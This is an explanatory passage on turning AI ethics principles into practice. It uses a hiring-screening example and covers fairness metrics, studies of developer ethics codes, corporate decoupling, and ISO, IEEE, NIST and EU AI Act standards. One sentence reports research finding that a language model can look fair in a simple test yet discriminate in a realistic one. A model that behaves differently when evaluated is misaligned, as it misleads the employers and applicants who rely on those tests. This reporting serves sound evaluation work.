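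Redress has to arrive in time to help. If a review takes six weeks and the job goes to someone else after three, the applicant gains nothing from winning. Individual reviews also depend on people asking for them, and a rejected applicant can't see that her group has been passing less often. When the quarterly check finds a fault, the employer should recheck the rejected applications without being asked.

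### Two published methods

The VCIO model, which the AI Ethics Impact Group published in 2020, is named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. For the screening tool, the value is fairness, and the criterion is that capable people have an equal chance in both groups. The indicator is the gap between the groups' true positive rates, and the observables are the counts from the work-sample test. Separating the levels helps people see where they disagree. A union and an employer may agree on the value and the criterion but disagree only about whether a work sample is a good test of capability.

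Ethics-based auditing compares what an organisation does with the principles it has adopted. Munn describes a version by Raji and colleagues that lets developers audit their work at each stage of building a system. Such an audit could catch a vendor that agreed to use work samples but switched to managers' ratings halfway through because they were cheaper. A VCIO table drawn up at the start wouldn't reveal the switch. But an auditor who had only the word "fairness" would have nothing definite to check, so it makes sense to draw up the table's levels first and then audit against them.

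Neither method specifies who should interpret the principles. For military AI, *From AI ethics principles to practices* (Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas, 2024) assigns this to an independent ethics board with members from several interested groups. The board decides how finely to divide the system's life cycle, derives requirements from the principles, and sets criteria for balancing principles that conflict. Such a board would be excessive for an employer that hires 20 people a year, but could be reasonable for a vendor whose tool screens applicants for hundreds of employers.

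### When principles conflict

Privacy and fairness both appear in most guidelines, but they conflict in the case of the screening tool. A common privacy rule is to collect no more personal data than necessary, but the employer can't calculate an impact ratio unless it knows which group each applicant belongs to. Jobin and colleagues noticed the same tension between calls for larger, more diverse datasets to reduce bias and calls to give people more control over their data.

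The employer could let people describe their own race and sex instead of guessing from their names or photographs. Jacobs and Wallach prefer this, and advise against guessing because the categories are themselves contested and wrong guesses can do harm.

Letting applicants choose whether to state their group respects privacy better, but it can hide a gap in selection rates. Suppose 1,000 people from each group apply, and the tool passes 500 from A and 400 from B, so the true impact ratio is 0.8. In group A, half the applicants state their group, and 50% of them pass, the same rate as the rest. In group B, 600 people state their group, of whom 276 (46%) pass. The 400 who decline do worse, with 124 (31%) passing, perhaps because some of them had reason to expect discrimination. An impact ratio calculated only from those who answered would be 0.92.

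A sensible compromise is to ask everyone, let them decline, keep the answers away from recruiters, and delete the individual records after the test. The employer should also publish the response rate, so readers know how much the ratio might miss.

Legislators should decide whether employers must collect the data, because they answer to applicants as well as employers and can make the rule binding on everyone. The US federal guidelines already call for employers to keep such records. Mittelstadt points out that there is no universally accepted ranking of principles to appeal to in a conflict like this. An engineer shouldn't settle it by choosing which columns go into a database. The employer shouldn't have the final say either, because an employer that collects no data will never find a gap and can cite privacy as a respectable reason not to look. Within the law, a panel that includes applicants'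 representatives could decide how to ask the question and who sees the answers.

### Principles trained into language models

Developers of language models also write down principles and train their models to follow them. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

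The revision removed much of the detailed guidance on style, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). It kept an order of authority for conflicting instructions, in which OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This order determines whose instructions come first, which most of the guidelines that Jobin and colleagues reviewed did not do. But if an employer hasn't chosen a meaning of fairness, the order doesn't determine which one a model should apply when assessing CVs.

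Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the document solid but says many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little help in difficult cases. Mittelstadt made much the same complaint about principles for people, which everyone agrees on until a hard case forces a choice. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026) that OpenAI accepts that its current models don't fully reflect the new text and is exploring other ways to train them.

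An employer therefore can't treat a model's published values as evidence that it will screen applicants fairly. Karvonen and Marks found that a model can also look fair in a simple test and discriminate in a realistic one. The employer needs to test the model with its own job description and prompt, and to withhold some of the test CVs from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the tool to do well on them.

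## Do guidelines and codes change what developers do?

Showing developers a code of ethics probably changes little by itself. Guidelines seem to work better when a company builds them into its procedures and gives someone the time and authority to apply them, but most of the evidence for this comes from interviews. Researchers have barely begun to measure whether applicants, borrowers or patients get fairer treatment as a result.

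Suppose the vendor of the screening tool adopts a guideline that its engineers should compare groups A and B before every release. The engineers might know about the guideline (awareness), say they would delay a release to follow it (intention), and run the comparison and record the result (a change in process). More of the capable applicants in group B might then get interviews, which is the outcome those applicants care about. None of these steps guarantees the next. An engineer can run the comparison, find an impact ratio of 0.76, and release the tool anyway because a customer is waiting.

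### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and updated it in 2018. The ACM intends the code to be a basis for ethical decisions. To test whether it is, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 11 workplace scenarios to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

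Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. A randomly chosen half learned that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. The control group learned only that the backbone was "strong ethical standards". Everyone then chose between two actions in each scenario, or said they were unsure. In one scenario, they could copy data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office.

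The two groups' answers did not differ significantly on any scenario, among either students or professionals. The researchers had picked scenarios on which people in a pilot study disagreed, since people don't need a code to make an easy decision. They also tracked whether students opened the page with the full code, and excluding the two who had hardly looked at it did not change the result.

One scenario resembled "Dieselgate", the scandal in which Volkswagen programmed some diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Participants had to decide whether to write software that would evade a test. Of the 49 professionals who saw the ACM code, 21 (43%) said they would write it, compared with 21 of the 56 (38%) who didn't see the code. Yet 100 of these 105 professionals said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

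This is weaker evidence against codes than it may seem. The control group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal, and both might have helped equally. An employer that has never mentioned ethics to its developers can't tell from this experiment whether a code would make a difference.

The samples were also small, so the five-point gap on the test-evading software is statistically compatible with the code having any effect from a 13-point drop to a 24-point rise. If the code cut the share from 40% to 25%, an experiment of this size would detect the drop only a little more than a third of the time. The answers were also hypothetical, and people who have just read a code may behave differently when their manager is pressing them to deliver the software.

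Research in other fields is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Codes may therefore work in some settings, but the ACM code seems to add little, at least on first reading, to a plain statement that the company has high standards.

### Do scandals teach more than codes?

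After the questionnaire, participants could say whether any scenario reminded them of a news story. Of the 63 students, 19 mentioned Dieselgate, and none of them had agreed to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. If knowing the story were unrelated to the answers, a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1.3% of the time (p = .013).

McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may make better decisions if they can see how their work resembles a famous scandal. The idea is plausible and would be easy to try, but the students weren't randomly assigned to know about Dieselgate. Those who followed the news may already have been more cautious, or more interested in the consequences of software. Only one professional mentioned the scandal, so the study couldn't show whether the pattern held among working developers. A better test would be to tell a random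 half of participants about the scandal before showing them a scenario.

The scandal itself is a reason for doubt. Some Volkswagen engineers already knew that something was wrong and objected to the cheating software, but they took their objections to management and not to the authorities.

### Data, reminders and advice

In a larger experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured what engineers produced instead of what they said they would do. They asked roughly 400 machine learning engineers to write a program that predicts people's maths ability from the kind of biographical facts found on a job application. Most were taking a university bootcamp, and 60 were freelancers. The researchers ran the finished programs on 20,000 people whose real test scores they knew. They also compared the predictions for pairs of candidates who were identical except for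 gender.

The registered plan for the experiment in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill and Dell'Acqua, 2019) tied students' grades and freelancers' bonuses to accuracy, so the engineers had good reasons to try. Most of them trained their programs on a convenient sample that fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths and was biased against women. The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups.

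| What the engineers received | Result |
|---|---|
| Skewed data only | The baseline for comparison |
| Representative data | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Skewed data and a reminder that it might be biased | Better accuracy, but mainly from less scatter |
| Skewed data, the reminder and technical advice | Less bias among those who understood the advice; most didn't follow it |

Representative data did the most to reduce bias. About a third of its benefit came from the engineers' behaviour, because those with representative data worked longer and responded more strongly to incentives. Extra work achieves more with such data, so these engineers had more reason to do it.

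The result for reminders needs some explanation. Suppose a woman's real score is 250, and five engineers' programs predict 200, 220, 240, 260 and 280. The average prediction is 240, so the programs underrate her by 10 points on average. That is the bias. The predictions are also widely scattered, which statisticians measure as variance. The average squared error combines the two:

average squared error = bias² + variance

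The average squared error here is 10² + 800 = 900. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, and their programs predict 230, 235, 240, 245 and 250, the average squared error falls to 10² + 50 = 150, but the average prediction is still 10 points too low. A reminder like this might give a vendor a more accurate tool that underrates group B as much as before.

The technical advice was a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample. Engineers who understood it reduced bias, although they may have been better programmers to begin with. Most engineers didn't follow it, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. In their plan, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned that programmers might misunderstand, ignore or misapply the new techniques. A company that adds a technical appendix to its ethics guidelines should therefore expect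 to help people use it.

Another common proposal is to hire a more diverse team. The researchers found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers or engineers who scored low on a psychological test of unconscious gender bias wrote less biased programs. But programs by engineers of the same gender tended to have similar errors, so averaging the predictions of a man's program and a woman's program improved accuracy. For example, if two programs each have an error variance of 100, the variance of their average is 100 × (1 + r) / 2, where r is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.6 the variance falls to 80, and with a correlation of 0.2 it falls to 60.

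For the screening tool, these results favour paying for better records of group B applicants before paying for a reminder. But the experiment tested only one fault in the data, an unrepresentative sample. The outcome was a score on a standardised maths test, which is much more objective than a manager's rating. If managers underrate capable people in group B, even a representative sample of their ratings will contain that error.

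### More people know about the problem

Plenty of evidence from outside experiments indicates that developers have become more aware of AI ethics. In studies from 2019 to 2022, Deng and colleagues found many developers who hadn't thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work, and some who believed their work raised no ethical issues at all. Later studies describe people in many roles who can explain why these issues matter. Vaast, for example, interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they saw a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously, which a change of sample can't explain.

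Work practices have changed too. Some companies now employ AI ethics specialists, and documentation has become more routine. Before about 2022, engineers often kept no record of why they had chosen a feature or a metric. More recent studies describe teams that record model failures and user complaints, and a few people whose performance targets include good documentation. This evidence of changed process comes largely from what practitioners told researchers.

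For *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries who worked on AI in various roles. Familiarity with ethical principles varied more within roles than between them. Its best predictor was familiarity with government initiatives on AI, particularly the EU's AI Act, though this may only mean that people interested in the subject read about both.

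People also interpreted the work differently depending on their role. Managers concentrated on guidelines and training, while developers checked a model's outputs across groups of people. Security and privacy staff focused mainly on traditional measures such as encryption and access control. A security specialist at the screening tool's vendor might therefore consider the ethical work done once applicants' data are safe, even if nobody has compared selection rates across groups.

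The growth in specialist jobs may also be less impressive than it looks. In *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development*, Donig tracked what she calls the "Responsible Tech" workforce. Ethics-focused jobs, such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor, fell from 58% of it in 2021 to 8% in 2025, while jobs focused on compliance and regulation grew rapidly. The number of ethics-focused jobs could still have risen if the whole workforce grew enough, for example from 58 of 100 jobs to 80 of 1,000. But Donig describes the field as having "largely evaporated". Studies that interview people in these jobs will also tend to miss those who have lost them.

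### Decoupling

Awareness often fails to change products. Sociologists use the term decoupling for a gap between an organisation's published commitments and its daily practice. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms of it. In policy–practice decoupling, people don't follow the policy. In means–ends decoupling, they follow it, but it does little to produce the intended result.

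Suppose the screening tool's vendor requires a fairness review before each release. If engineers skip the review when they are busy, the vendor is not following its own policy. If they complete every review but managers count only the completed forms, the vendor is following the policy without checking whether it makes the tool fairer. The second problem is harder to spot, because the vendor can truthfully report that it reviewed every release. It is also more likely when results are hard to measure and when the pressure for a policy comes from outside. Both are often true of AI ethics.

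Ali and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Coworkers were usually friendly to the ethics staff and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff had to rely on persuasion because senior managers rarely gave them authority over products.

Launch dates were a common obstacle. Product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model. By then, any serious change would delay the launch. One interviewee recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Some ethics staff tried to persuade product teams to pay for new data or a fairness evaluation out of their own budgets.

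Companies also judged teams by targets such as revenue and monthly users. An intern had to find evidence that a company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing it down to prevent harm, but he never saw any strong enough to convince anyone. In other teams, engineers who received a fairness toolkit asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and there was often no clear answer.

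Frequent reorganisations made persuasion harder. The same intern had three bosses in three months and couldn't find out what earlier teams had already tried. An ethics specialist who has spent a year earning a product manager's trust may have to start again with a new one.

Staff who raised concerns also took personal risks. One, who had started his company's work on AI ethics, left because he expected to become the person who had to report any serious problem, with no protection if he did. Some women and people of colour said they had experienced discrimination themselves and felt they had to speak up, but met more hostility when they did.

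These accounts come mostly from people whose job is to promote ethics, who may overestimate how much their colleagues neglect it. But Ali and colleagues also found some evidence of neglect from people outside ethics roles. One director told them that he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced there, although academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

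### Low priority

In more than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, researchers also reported that companies gave ethical work a lower priority than other AI development. Managers assigned engineers to build models first, which left few people to test the models for fairness. Start-ups had even less time and money for ethical work than large companies did.

That count doesn't mean that three-quarters of companies neglect AI ethics. Researchers often study a subject because they think something is wrong with it, and several papers may describe the same few firms. Most of the studies cover work on traditional predictive models without focusing specifically on generative AI, and few include practitioners in Asia. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, part of the industry they are assessing, though their findings are unfavorable to it. The finding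 is credible because it appears consistently from 2019 to 2025 and across many kinds of job.

Vague guidelines add to the problem. More than 100 of the studies found that policies, tools and guidelines were too general for the work people were doing. One of them, a survey of over 1,000 executives in the United States and Europe, found that companies struggled to apply guidelines published by large technology firms because the advice wasn't tied to particular stages of development. An engineer can't tell from a rule such as "consider fairness throughout" when to act.

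*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), a University of Manchester announcement, describes a study with similar findings, based on interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily identify problems such as unfair automated decisions, but many felt unable to add the safeguards they wanted. The researchers call this "ethical awareness without ethical agency" and blame deadlines, box-ticking procedures and rewards for speed.

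Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the research, goes a little too far in concluding that training individual engineers harder won't make the difference. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, engineers were free to correct their programs and had an incentive to do so, but most failed to follow simple advice. Those who understood the advice did better. Engineers need to know how to reduce bias, but they probably also need the authority to delay a launch.

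Developers may also lack colleagues to discuss difficult choices with. *Excuses, Excuses*, a philosophical paper that draws on existing studies of AI developers, argues that they feel responsible for more than their narrow role but have no strong professional community to scrutinise their decisions. A code can't provide that scrutiny if each developer reads it alone.

### When guidelines do make a difference

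Some companies have made ethics part of their normal development process. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at firms that required an impact assessment at the start. If it identified a sensitive use, a committee had to approve the product. The interviewees mostly liked this system. They had mixed feelings about checklists, which don't fix a product by themselves, but they valued that a worrying answer could bring in an expert.

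Ethics staff also had good experiences when a team consulted them while it was still deciding what to build, because a suggestion could then change the product's direction without delaying a launch. For the screening tool, a reviewer at this stage could ask whether managers' ratings are a suitable target. If the reviewer asks only after the vendor has trained the model on those ratings, changing the target could mean redoing months of work.

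Deng and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which practitioners credited Google's People + AI Guidebook, which gives design advice to product teams, with helping them see risks to customers that they had overlooked. In another study, data scientists and product managers rewrote the items on a fairness checklist to suit their own work and tools. Earlier research had found that practitioners rarely used such checklists. Guidelines seem more useful when the people following them can adapt them, although a team could also remove the difficult parts.

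Some researchers now design tools with the people who will use them. Farsight, developed with ten AI practitioners, helps teams identify possible harms while they build early prototypes with language models. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed a tool or procedure for a particular application, field or stage of development. Co-design projects can show that practitioners find a tool useful, but not that using it makes products fairer.

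Some start-ups say that their principles have cost them money, which is a different kind of contrary evidence. *Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022) reports a survey of AI start-ups from early 2021, which received 225 responses. Of the firms, 58% had adopted ethical principles for AI, and more than half of those reported at least one costly step because of them. The table uses the 160 firms in the main analysis, of which 93 had principles.

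| Step the firm attributed to its principles | Firms | Share of firms with principles |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down business | 37 | 40% |
| Stopped using some training data | 33 | 35% |
| Dismissed an employee | 10 | 11% |

A company that turns down a customer has done more than publish a statement. But only about 6% of the start-ups the researchers contacted responded. The true share with principles would be about 3% if none of the others had them, and about 97% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but founders who care about ethics may have been more willing to answer, and the researchers' adjustments for differences such as age and location can't correct for that. Firms may also have credited their principles with decisions they would have made anyway.

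A firm that stops using data on sex or race gives up something valuable, but this may not help the people it is meant to protect. As the census experiments showed, the model may infer the same information from other columns. Losing the data can also make the bias harder to measure. The survey is evidence about process and doesn't establish whether anyone got a fairer decision.

Start-ups that shared data with large technology firms were about 23 percentage points more likely to have principles than those that didn't. They were also more likely to report each of the three costly steps. Bessen and colleagues suggest that the larger firms may pass on their own standards, or may prefer partners that already have standards. Either way, an employer that buys a screening tool could have similar influence by requiring a fairness review in the contract.

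Large companies have also refused business. In June 2020, Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to the police, following similar moves by Amazon and IBM. Bessen and colleagues cite this as an example of firms turning down work that conflicts with their principles. The effect of the principles is difficult to separate from that of public pressure, since both gave the companies reason to refuse.

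### Ethics washing

Critics often accuse companies of ethics washing, which Ali and colleagues define, quoting the journalist Khari Johnson, as "fabricating or exaggerating a company's interest in equitable AI systems". Ethics washing involves a false impression of the company's motives, whereas decoupling can happen even when a vendor sincerely wants fair software but fails to give its reviewers enough time.

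Deng and colleagues cite research from 2019 and 2024 that describes organisations using fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations. Employees in other studies worried that their work had become a box-ticking exercise. Ali and colleagues nevertheless consider ethics washing too simple an explanation, because the ethics staff they interviewed sometimes succeeded in changing products, even with little support.

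Outsiders usually can't see a company's motives, but they can ask what it has given up to follow its principles. An employer choosing a screening tool could ask the vendor when an ethics review last delayed a release, what the reviewers found and who made the decision. A new vendor may not have an example yet. If a vendor has released 30 versions and no review has ever delayed one, either its engineers are unusually good at avoiding ethical problems or its reviewers have little power.

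A company can also change its principles. In 2018 Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025, when two senior executives wrote about global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Google made the change publicly, so it was neither decoupling nor ethics washing. But it shows how little protection a voluntary commitment gives to people who rely on it, because a company can rewrite a principle that no longer matches its practice.

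### Measuring outcomes

Of the studies described here, the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues comes closest to measuring outcomes. It measured how accurately the programs predicted real people's test scores, but nobody won or lost a job because of the predictions.

A large vendor could randomly choose half of its product teams to follow a new review procedure, then ask applicants to complete work samples that assessors mark without seeing names. If the procedure works, those teams' tools should pass more of the capable applicants in group B than the other teams' tools do. The vendor would have to assign whole teams, because engineers who work on the same product share code and can't follow different procedures.

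That makes the experiment much bigger than it first appears. Applicants who face the same tool tend to get similar treatment, so each additional one provides less new information. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of applicants by

1 + (m − 1) × c

where m is the number of applicants per team and c is the correlation between results within a team. Suppose 20 teams each have 400 applicants and the correlation is 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 399 × 0.05, or about 21, so the 8,000 applicants provide roughly as much information as 380 independent ones. Adding more applicants for the same 20 teams would hardly help. The vendor would need more teams, or would have to run the experiment jointly with other vendors.

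Outside researchers would also need access, which companies rarely give. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. A vendor could run the experiment itself, but it could then withhold a disappointing result.

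## What do technical standards settle?

The best-known AI standards define terms and set out the steps an organisation must follow, but they don't set a pass mark for fairness. Each organisation decides how large a gap between groups it will accept, so engineers who can't find out from their company how fair a product has to be won't find the answer in these standards.

A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out an agreed way of making, testing or managing something. Following it is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. For bicycle helmets, a test standard describes how far to drop a helmet and how to record the force that reaches the head. A product standard sets the largest force a helmet may let through. A management-system standard requires the manufacturer to have a working procedure for checking helmets and dealing with faults. A manufacturer with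 excellent procedures can still sell mediocre helmets if it sets low targets.

Many international AI standards come from SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Experts, many of them employed by companies, draft the text, and national standards bodies vote on it. By July 2026 the committee had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The published standards include one on AI terminology and a specification for treating unwanted bias in models that classify people or predict a number.

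### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. Suppose the vendor of the applicant-screening tool wants a certificate. It first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. Staff assess the risks, decide how to treat each one, and compare their decisions with the standard's list of 38 controls on matters such as data quality and information for users. The vendor may leave out a control if it records why. It must also assess how the tool could affect individuals and society. Once the management system is running, the vendor must monitor it, audit it internally, report to senior managers and correct failures.

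An outside certification body then reads the documents, interviews staff and samples the records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with yearly checks. A companion standard from 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the certification bodies.

The certificate means that the auditors found that the vendor's management system met the standard, within the stated scope, at the time they looked. They don't have to test the screening tool for bias. Suppose the vendor's policy promises fair hiring, but its staff calculate the impact ratio every quarter and keep getting 0.6. Senior managers discuss the figure, decide that it reflects different base rates, accept the risk and sign the minutes. The vendor can keep its certificate, and a competitor that retrains its tool whenever the ratio drops below 0.9 would hold the same one.

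A certificate can still help an employer choose between vendors. A certified vendor should have an impact assessment, a record of known risks and a named person responsible for them, so the employer can ask to see the quarterly figures. The employer should also check the certificate's scope, because it may cover a different product.

### Values, bias and risk

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has published standards that deal more directly with ethics. IEEE 7000, from 2021, describes how to find out which values a planned system affects and how to design for them. The vendor would consult applicants and other affected people, rank the values that emerge, and turn them into requirements for the software. If applicants want a chance to explain gaps in their CVs, one requirement might be a text box that a recruiter has to read before rejecting anyone. IEEE 7000 doesn't determine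 which values should come first, so a vendor that ranks speed above fairness can follow the same steps.

Under IEEE 7003, a 2024 standard on algorithmic bias, an organisation identifies who could suffer from bias, checks whether its data represent them, assesses the risks and monitors for changes after release. It records its decisions in a "bias profile", which it maintains throughout the system's life. For the screening tool, the profile would show why the vendor compared groups A and B, why it chose equal true positive rates over equal selection rates, and what gap it considered acceptable. Someone who disagrees with those choices would at least know who made them and why.

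The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It is voluntary guidance with no certification. It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out the system's context and risks), measure (assess those risks) and manage (decide what to do about them). One item under "measure" calls for organisations to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST leaves the level of acceptable risk to the organisation, or to any law that applies.

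| Document | Process | Fairness metric | Fairness threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required for a certificate | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses |
| IEEE 7000 | Prescribed, from values to design requirements | None | None |
| IEEE 7003 | Prescribed, with a bias profile as the record | The organisation chooses and gives reasons | The organisation chooses and gives reasons |
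| NIST framework | Recommended | The organisation chooses | The organisation chooses |

The gaps in the last two columns are reasonable because these documents cover everything from chatbots to medical scanners, and a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 would make no sense for software that looks for tumours. Even within hiring, fairness metrics conflict when base rates differ. A threshold therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as a standard for one particular use, a contract or a law.

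### The presumption of conformity

European harmonised standards have more legal force. Since 1985, EU product laws have stated essential requirements and left the technical details to standards, as the European Commission explains in its reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint committee, JTC 21, prepares drafts for public comment. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

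From then on, a company that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it doesn't. A company can instead prove compliance in another way, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its method is good enough.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to reach this stage. CEN and CENELEC adopted it in July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It applies to providers of AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The contents list of a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, includes a compliance strategy, documentation, a quality policy, and roles and responsibilities.

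A vendor that follows EN 18286 gets the presumption only for its quality management system. It must show separately that it has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and human oversight. The presumption doesn't protect an employer from a discrimination claim, because discrimination law imposes separate duties.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a vendor the presumption of conformity. The Commission decided that the standard couldn't cover the AI Act's rule on quality management, partly because the two define risk differently. ISO/IEC 42001 defines it as the effect of uncertainty, which could include the loss of a big customer, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A vendor could therefore manage its commercial risks well while neglecting the risk to applicants.

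### Where the European standards stand

The other main standards are late. JTC 21 has existed since June 2021, and the Commission made its first formal request in 2023. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging, was due to go out for comment in February 2025, according to its catalogue entry. It went out in May 2026, more than 15 months late. The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, went out about eight months late, according to its listed dates. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out in May 2026.

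| Standard ("pr" marks a draft) | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In legal effect since October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Out for comment in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Out for comment in May 2026; publication listed for May 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Out for comment in May 2026; publication listed for January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Still under development in July 2026 |
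| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | Still under development in July 2026 |

The bias standard matters most to applicants. Its title includes "concepts, measures and requirements" for managing bias, so it may go further than IEEE 7003 and prescribe particular metrics. Until the Commission cites the standard, a vendor can use methods from the international specification on unwanted bias, but this gives no presumption of conformity.

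In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work. A draft normally goes through public comment and then a formal vote. Under the new procedure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive result at the comment stage can skip the vote, and CEN and CENELEC would address the comments in the next version. If the bias standard takes this route, a trade union could point out a serious flaw and the first version could still gain legal effect uncorrected.

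The Commission can write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards fail. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026, and it will now take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### Who makes the value choices?

A committee writing a bias standard specific enough to test a product has to choose a measure of fairness. The screening tool with equal error rates passes 500 people from group A and 380 from group B. It would comply with a standard that required equal error rates, but not with one that required an impact ratio of 0.8. To meet the second standard, the vendor would have to change the tool so that it passed at least 400 people from group B. Elected legislators could debate that choice of measure in public,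 whereas JTC 21 works mostly in private.

The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards makes such choices hard to avoid. Under the checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests, but it should also avoid interpreting the law. A committee can probably do both for a helmet strap, but the AI Act gives no figure for an acceptable gap between groups, so a committee that writes a bias test with a pass mark has to decide something that legislators left open.

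*Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, argues that technology firms dominate the standards committees and so are writing the rules for their own products. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policy on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic", and that standards had never before been used to implement requirements on fundamental rights and bias.

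The Commission disputes the claim about membership, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. But the results are on an internal platform, and the membership list doesn't show members' employers, so outsiders can't check either account. A headcount also doesn't measure influence. A company can pay several employees to attend every meeting for years, while the European Trade Union Confederation receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, not just AI.

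The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) points out that participants must respect a code of conduct that includes transparency. The code also forbids them to reveal who said something outside the official minutes without that person's consent. CEN and CENELEC also keep working documents within the organisations involved. These rules may help competitors speak frankly, but they prevent a rejected applicant from finding out who argued for a weaker test.

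Finished standards are easier to access than they used to be. Standards bodies normally sell their standards, but in 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that the ruling applies to standards it has cited, which now include EN 18286. It still refuses access to drafts and minutes, on the grounds that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

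Corporate Europe Observatory took its complaint to the European Ombudsman, who decided the case on 25 November 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration, concluding that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that its review of their work was meaningful. But the Ombudsman also encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open. The decision does not settle the argument about legitimacy. The Commission can reject a bad standard, but it says it has no power to interfere in the technical content while the committee is drafting.

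Consultation is wider than the critics suggest. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality and risk management. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). National governments and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after its citation. The process may also become more open, because the Commission has proposed a new standardisation regulation with extra requirements on transparency and inclusiveness. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes these requirements on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open technology.

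### What a standard could settle without choosing a threshold

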